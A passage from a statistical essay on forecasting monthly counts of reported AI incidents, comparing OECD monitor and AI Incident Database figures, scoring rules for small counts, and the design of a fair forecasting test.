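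Several published figures show roughly how much the versions differ. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* describes a Statista chart, based on the monitor, that shows just over 200 entries a month in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. The chart refers to "content incidents", so its scope is unclear. It probably covers most of the monitor, though, because its January figure is close to the 435 that AI News gives for the same month, citing Stanford HAI.

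*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) uses a copy of the monitor's data with far fewer entries. The copy has 2,206 entries for the 23 months after ChatGPT's release, an average of 96 a month, up from 12 a month before the release. The 844 entries that Cebrian and colleagues report for a single month equal 38% of that total. The reason for the gap is unclear. The copy may include only some of the monitor's entries, and the paper gives both October 2024 and December 2025 as dates for its data.

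The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a monthly average of about 330 for 2025. According to the OECD, the monitor's running total rose from 16,133 on 29 June 2026 to 18,935 on 10 November. That is about 640 a month, although some of the rise could come from the reclassification of older entries.

| Period | Version of the data | Entries a month |
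|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Used for the forecast | 844 at the peak |
| Early 2024 | Statista's chart | Just over 200 |
| December 2022 to October 2024 | Copy with 3,494 entries | 96 on average |
| 2025 | Figure published that year | About 330 on average |
| January 2026 | Stanford HAI and Statista | 435 to nearly 500 |
| July to early November 2026 | Change in the running total | About 640 on average |

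The change of method probably explains most of the drop from the peak in the forecast's data to the 2025 average, which is less than half as high. The best scenario might also suggest such a drop, but in Statista's version the count rose between early 2024 and January 2026.

The latest counts have the same problem. The average scenario looks almost exactly right, since growth of 14% a year from 500 in October 2024 gives about 640 by September 2026. But if the new method gives just over 200 for early 2024, the count has since grown by around 50% a year, faster than in the worst scenario. A fair test would need the whole series counted with one method, and a copy of the data saved on the day of the forecast.

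Growth in news coverage also complicates forecasting. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, so AI news must have grown even faster than the count. A forecaster could predict the volume of AI news and the share about incidents separately. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing 14 themes by their share of coverage. Shares are less affected by growth in the news, but they also change when the definition of an incident changes.

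### From 17,600 entries to 9,001 incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the monitor with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another public record that people edit by hand. They used language models to check whether each entry in the monitor described actual harm and whether an AI system had contributed to it. They then merged entries about the same incident, including entries about later lawsuits and investigations.

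| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries in the monitor, mid-September 2026 | About 17,600 |
| Incidents from the monitor after screening and merging | 6,129 |
| Incidents from the two hand-edited databases | 2,872 |
| All incidents | 9,001 |
| Incidents involving a company that files with the US financial regulator | 2,230 |
| Those with company filings both before and after the incident | 1,901 |

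The 6,129 incidents that remained equal only about 35% of the number of entries in the monitor. Hazards explain much of the reduction. If they still made up 37% of entries, about 11,000 entries were incidents, and a little over half of those remained. The other incidents failed the screening, repeated another entry or were merged into an incident from the other two databases.

If the share that remains were constant, the raw count would be too high but would still show the right growth rate. There is little reason to expect a constant share, because the OECD's classes have changed and a heavily reported incident can produce more duplicates than an obscure one.

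In the pooled data, for incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date in the database, the median delay between them was 117 days, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days. Forecasting next month's entries therefore partly means predicting news about harm that began more than a year earlier.

The 1,901 incidents in the paper's full title are those the researchers could compare with company filings, to see whether firms had warned investors of the risk. With this last selection, malicious use falls from 43% of all incidents to 8% of the subset, partly because the records often don't name the company behind the AI system, while failures of AI systems rise from 13% to 30%. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the subset, so a forecast based on it would mostly concern their products.

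## How the cases compare

The table compares the cases on the features that matter most for a forecast. "Interval" means the typical time between one event and the events it causes.

| Case | Size of counts | Dependence on recent counts | Reporting | Interval | Horizon | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, six US states | Often thousands a week | Strong | Corrected afterwards | Known | 1–2 weeks | Yes |
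| COVID-19, Europe | Often thousands a week | Strong | Varied with testing | Known | 1–4 weeks | Yes |
| Simulated outbreaks | At least 10 patients in hospital | Strong | Exact | Set by the simulation | 1–2 weeks | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | About 7 a day | Mostly shared growth | One editor's selection | Unknown | 1 year | One yearly total |
| Self-driving incidents | 0–4 a month | Almost none | Uneven press coverage | None expected | 1–12 months | No |
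| Deepfake incidents | Up to about 13 a month | Unclear | Many late entries | Unknown | 1–12 months | No |
| AI Incident Database, yearly | About 100–400 a year | Mostly growth | Totals rise for years | Unknown | Up to 5 years | Three test years |
| OECD monitor, monthly | Hundreds a month | Mostly growth | Method changed in 2024 | Unknown | Up to 6 years | No |

No series of AI incidents has both large counts and stable reporting, and none has a known interval between events. The COVID-19 result also combines several findings, not all of which depend on the same features of the data.

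### The COVID-19 finding, claim by claim

Banholzer and colleagues found that knowledge of how the disease spreads added little to forecasts one or two weeks ahead. The same probably holds for self-driving incidents, but only because their recent counts contain so little information that any well-fitted model forecasts close to the average. Whether it holds for deepfakes is still unknown, because scammers may copy one another and nobody has published a forecast from a contagion model.

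The Gaussian process ranked first for COVID-19 cases, but that result does not carry over to AI incidents. Its pull towards earlier levels helped at the end of COVID-19 waves but contributed to a deepfake forecast that was far too low. The version used for COVID-19 also models the logarithm of the count, so it cannot handle a month with no incidents. A forecaster could instead use a Gaussian process for the expected count, which is always above zero, and add Poisson scatter. No one seems to have tested this on AI incidents.

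Whether the models' intervals would behave as they did for COVID-19 depends on the size of the counts. Suppose a model allows only for Poisson scatter, but its estimate of the rate is typically off by 20%. The table shows how much its errors would really vary:

| Expected count | Standard deviation the model assumes | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 84 | 1,400 |
| 640 | 25 | 130 |
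| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Overconfidence like that seen in EpiEstim is therefore a serious risk for forecasts of the OECD's monthly counts, but would hardly show in forecasts of monthly self-driving incidents. With a Poisson mean of 0.8 incidents a month, the range from 0 to 2 contains 95.3% of outcomes and the range from 0 to 3 contains 99.1%. A forecaster who gives 0 to 3 as a 95% interval will instead seem too cautious, even if the forecast is perfect.

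The statistical models' better record on surges is the hardest claim to transfer to AI incidents. Banholzer and colleagues defined a surge as a weekly rise of at least 25%. Suppose incidents occur independently at a constant rate of 0.8 a month, so the risk never changes and there is no real surge to predict. Almost a third of months would still count as surges compared with the month before, if any rise from zero qualifies. A forecaster who knew only the rate and the previous month's count would seem to predict these surges well, because a rise is likely after a month with no incidents and unlikely after a month with three. The area under the curve would be about 76%, the same as EpiEstim achieved for COVID-19 one week ahead.

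For small counts, a better definition would be a quarter with so many incidents that a constant-rate forecast gave it a probability below 5%. No one has compared mechanistic and statistical models using such a definition.

### Does the COVID-19 result count against contagion models?

There is a good argument that the COVID-19 finding also applies to reported AI incidents. Every COVID-19 case came from an earlier one, and epidemiologists had measured the generation interval. If mechanistic models had no visible advantage even then, they should do worse on AI incidents, where the mechanism is doubtful and the interval is a guess.

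However, a mechanism can fail to improve a forecast because the data already contain the same information. With thousands of cases a week, a forecaster can estimate the growth rate from the counts alone. Most counts of AI incidents are far smaller, so a correct mechanism could improve those forecasts more than it improved forecasts of COVID-19.

The mechanistic and statistical models also tied when all of them were tracking the same momentum, so the tie is little evidence of how they would compare on a series that has none. If each event raises next month's expected count by 0.2, one month's count explains only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the next month's, which is too little to improve either kind of model's forecasts much.

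These objections weaken the case against mechanistic models in general. They are a reason to look for a mechanism that applies to AI incidents, but they don't make contagion a better description of those incidents.

### Reporting and exposure

A more plausible mechanism is the path from a harm to a database entry, which Mengesha and colleagues divide into six steps. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's rules. If 80% of the harms that reach each step pass it, 26% end up in the database. If recognition then improves so that every harm passes that step, the count rises by a quarter without any increase in harm.

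Reporting delay is the part of this path with the best evidence. For COVID-19 deaths, a model of the delay between cases and deaths was far more accurate than a renewal model. For AI incidents, late entries have more than doubled some monthly counts, which matters more than any plausible contagion effect. The six-state comparison isn't evidence against a delay model, because it used case records that were already complete.

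The case for including exposure is weaker, because a forecaster has to predict exposure too, and incidents may not rise in proportion to it. For self-driving cars, assuming a constant rate of incidents per mile would raise a forecast of 0.8 incidents a month to 2.6, given the growth in mileage from 2024 to 2025. If incidents keep rising as slowly relative to mileage as they did over the past decade, the forecast would rise only to about 1.1. A model that estimates how closely incidents follow mileage is safer than one that assumes they rise in proportion, but a single decade provides little data for that estimate.

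### Comparing trends instead of forecasting counts

Mengesha and colleagues use exposure without making a forecast. They ask whether harm or exposure grew faster between two periods, and sort the answer into four classes:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from an authoritative record if there is one, from a combination of partial sources if not, and from experts if neither exists. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

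Each estimate also gets an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. A program draws many values from these ranges and classifies each draw. In the example of chatbots and self-harm, harm per conversation decreases in about 82% of draws and increases in about 14%. The method subtracts the smaller share from the larger, divides the remaining 68% or so among the four classes, and labels the rest "Unclassifiable". If the draws were split evenly between increases and decreases, nearly all the weight would be unclassifiable.

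This willingness to give no answer is an important advantage. Mengesha and colleagues found that US complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake investment scam, so the researchers did not classify the trend in these scams. A forecasting program returns a number no matter how weak the data are, as the three conflicting deepfake forecasts show.

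The procedure draws no trend from the database if fewer than three incidents match the question in either period. The self-harm example had only two matches in 2024, so its result depends on OpenAI's figures.

The method works best when a source's bias stays the same. If a database records 5% of harms in both years, the ratio between the two years' counts is still correct. The self-driving example breaks this condition, because the federal reporting rules changed in June 2025. In that example, Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 91%, using an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the number of crashes. A factor of 1.5 would lower the weight to about 75%. The factors are a matter of judgement, and the method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. Even so, it is a better guide than a forecast of the raw count to whether AI is becoming more harmful.

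### Scoring forecasts of small counts

Comparing forecasting models requires a score that works in months with no incidents. The logarithms used for COVID-19 work in those months only if the researcher first adds a constant to every forecast and outcome. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 for forecasts from the European hub and explains that the choice of constant affects both the scores and the rankings. As a rule of thumb, the constant makes little difference only when counts are more than five times as large. Self-driving incidents never exceed four a month, so adding 1 always matters.

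Suppose three months have 0, 0 and 4 incidents. Anna forecasts 1, 1 and 4, and Ben forecasts 0, 0 and 1. Their total errors are:

| Scale | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2 | 3 |
| Logarithm after adding 1 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Logarithm after adding 10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Anna does better on raw counts because she predicted the busy month. Adding one puts Ben ahead, because forecasting one incident in a month with none then counts as a twofold error. Adding ten puts Anna ahead again. Reporting honest probabilities is still the best strategy on every scale, but the choice of constant can determine which of two imperfect models scores better.

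Plain absolute error has a different flaw, which is that it rewards forecasts of the median, and this is zero when more than half the months have a count of zero. Someone who always forecast zero would then beat a forecaster who gave the correct average. *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, which deals with products that sell in small numbers, rejects several common error measures for count data and scores the whole forecast distribution instead.

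Two such scores suit AI incidents. The ranked probability score is the CRPS for whole numbers, with a sum instead of an integral, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count, so higher is better. If a forecast gives a 30% probability to exactly one incident and one occurs, the log score is ln 0.3, or −1.20.

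Like the CRPS, the log score is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities give the best score on average. *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (2024) uses only strictly proper scores to judge forecasts of counts.

Bosse and colleagues point out that the log score also avoids the need to choose a scale, since changing the scale does not affect the difference between two forecasters' scores. But the log score penalizes mistakes severely. After enough months without incidents, a renewal model with no background rate assigns zero probability to any incident, so it scores minus infinity when the next one occurs. That penalty is fair, but one rare surprise can also dominate a comparison between two reasonable models, so the ranked probability score is worth reporting as well.

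Calibration checks need a similar change. The usual method records where each outcome falls in the forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tests whether these positions are evenly spread. With a Poisson mean of 0.8, every month with no incidents is placed at 0.45 and no month is placed lower, so even a perfect forecast fails the test. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a method that would place each month with no incidents at random between 0 and 0.45. *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data* (Czado, Gneiting and Held, 2009) proposes a version without random numbers.

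The adjusted check can distinguish between models in practice. In *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012), negative binomial models of count data for Ericsson shares passed it, while all the Poisson models failed.

### How many months would a test need?

Even with a good score, a test needs enough months to distinguish a real advantage from luck. Suppose each event raises next month's expected count by $n$, and compare a model that knows this with one that assumes a constant rate. If the counts have Poisson scatter, the average gain in log score is about half the variance of the expected count divided by the mean count. That variance is about $n^2$ times the mean, so

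$$\text{gain per month} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

The monthly difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about $n$. Over $T$ months, the standard error of the average difference is therefore $n/\sqrt{T}$. The gain equals two standard errors when

$$T \approx \frac{16}{n^2}$$

| Rise in next month's expected count per event | Gain in log score a month | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
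| 0.09 (rough estimate for self-driving incidents) | 0.004 | About 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 64 |

A gain of 0.02 means the better model typically gives the actual count a probability about 2% higher, for example 30.6% instead of 30%. Detecting this gain would take 33 years of monthly data.

These figures assume that both models' parameters are known, that the background rate is constant and that an event affects only the following month. They also assume that the expected count stays close to its average, which is doubtful at 0.5. For a mean of 0.8 incidents a month, a fuller calculation gives roughly 440 months instead of 400, and 70 instead of 64. A test of this length would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many months.

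In practice, forecasters also have to estimate a model's parameters. With $N$ months of data, estimating each extra parameter lowers the log score by about $1/(2N)$ per forecast. At 25 months, that loss is 0.02, which cancels the whole gain from a true effect of 0.2. A forecaster with two years of data would do no better by including self-excitation, even though it exists.

The formula does not include the average count, so more incidents a month would shorten the test only if they let forecasters use weekly counts and the triggering was fast enough to show up from one week to the next. The lack of momentum in AI incident counts is therefore a bigger obstacle than their small size.

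### A fair head-to-head test

A fair test would give every model the data as they stood on the date of the forecast. The AI Incident Database's weekly snapshots, which go back to March 2021, make this possible. For each month since then, researchers could fit the models to that month's snapshot and forecast the number of incidents one, three and twelve months ahead. They would then compare each forecast with the target month's count as it stood one year after that month ended, so that every count included late entries from the same length of time.

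The models should differ in one feature at a time:

- a recent average with Poisson or negative binomial scatter, as the baseline
- the baseline plus an autoregression with freely estimated weights
- the baseline plus self-excitation that fades at a fixed rate
- the baseline plus exposure, using only figures published by the forecast date

Running each model with and without the same correction for reporting delay would show separately whether momentum, contagion, exposure and delay improve the forecasts. Researchers should choose the settings on an early part of the data and publish them before scoring the models on the rest. They should also sort incidents into categories with one fixed method, using only the text available when each forecast is made, because labels that editors added later would reveal information from after that date.

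Snapshots up to November 2026 would provide 56 target months for the one-month forecasts (April 2021 to November 2025), fewer than the 64 needed to detect even an effect of 0.5. Splitting the incidents into seven kinds of risk would give 392 monthly counts, but the same editors and news cycles affect all seven, so these counts would provide much less evidence than 392 independent ones. A first test could reveal large differences, such as the benefit of a delay correction, but probably not a modest contagion effect.

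The same test would be harder with the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues found that users could not download its data in bulk and had to combine exports of up to 100 results. Unless the OECD releases old versions of the data, researchers would have to start saving copies now.

### When a forecast of raw counts is useful

A raw count is the right thing to forecast when the workload depends on the number of entries. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by the time it held 1,460 incidents, or about four per incident. At the recent pace of 60 new incidents a month, editors would handle about 240 submissions a month, which would take 120 hours if each took half an hour. This forecast should include old cases and duplicate submissions because someone has to read them too.

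Staffing also depends on the busy months. If monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 60, enough staff for 70 incidents would be sufficient in about nine months out of ten. With the same mean but a negative binomial distribution with $\alpha$ = 0.1, the database would need enough staff for about 87 incidents to cover the same share of months. The budget therefore depends on the spread of the forecast, even if nobody knows why the counts vary.

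These forecasts can also reveal problems with the record. If the count suddenly falls far below its forecast range, a regular contributor may have stopped submitting or software may have failed.

Raw counts are much less useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first, because a minor collision counts as much as a death. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct this by weighting self-driving incidents from 1 for negligible harm to 50 for severe harm. But in the ratings they used, no incident counted as severe, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018.
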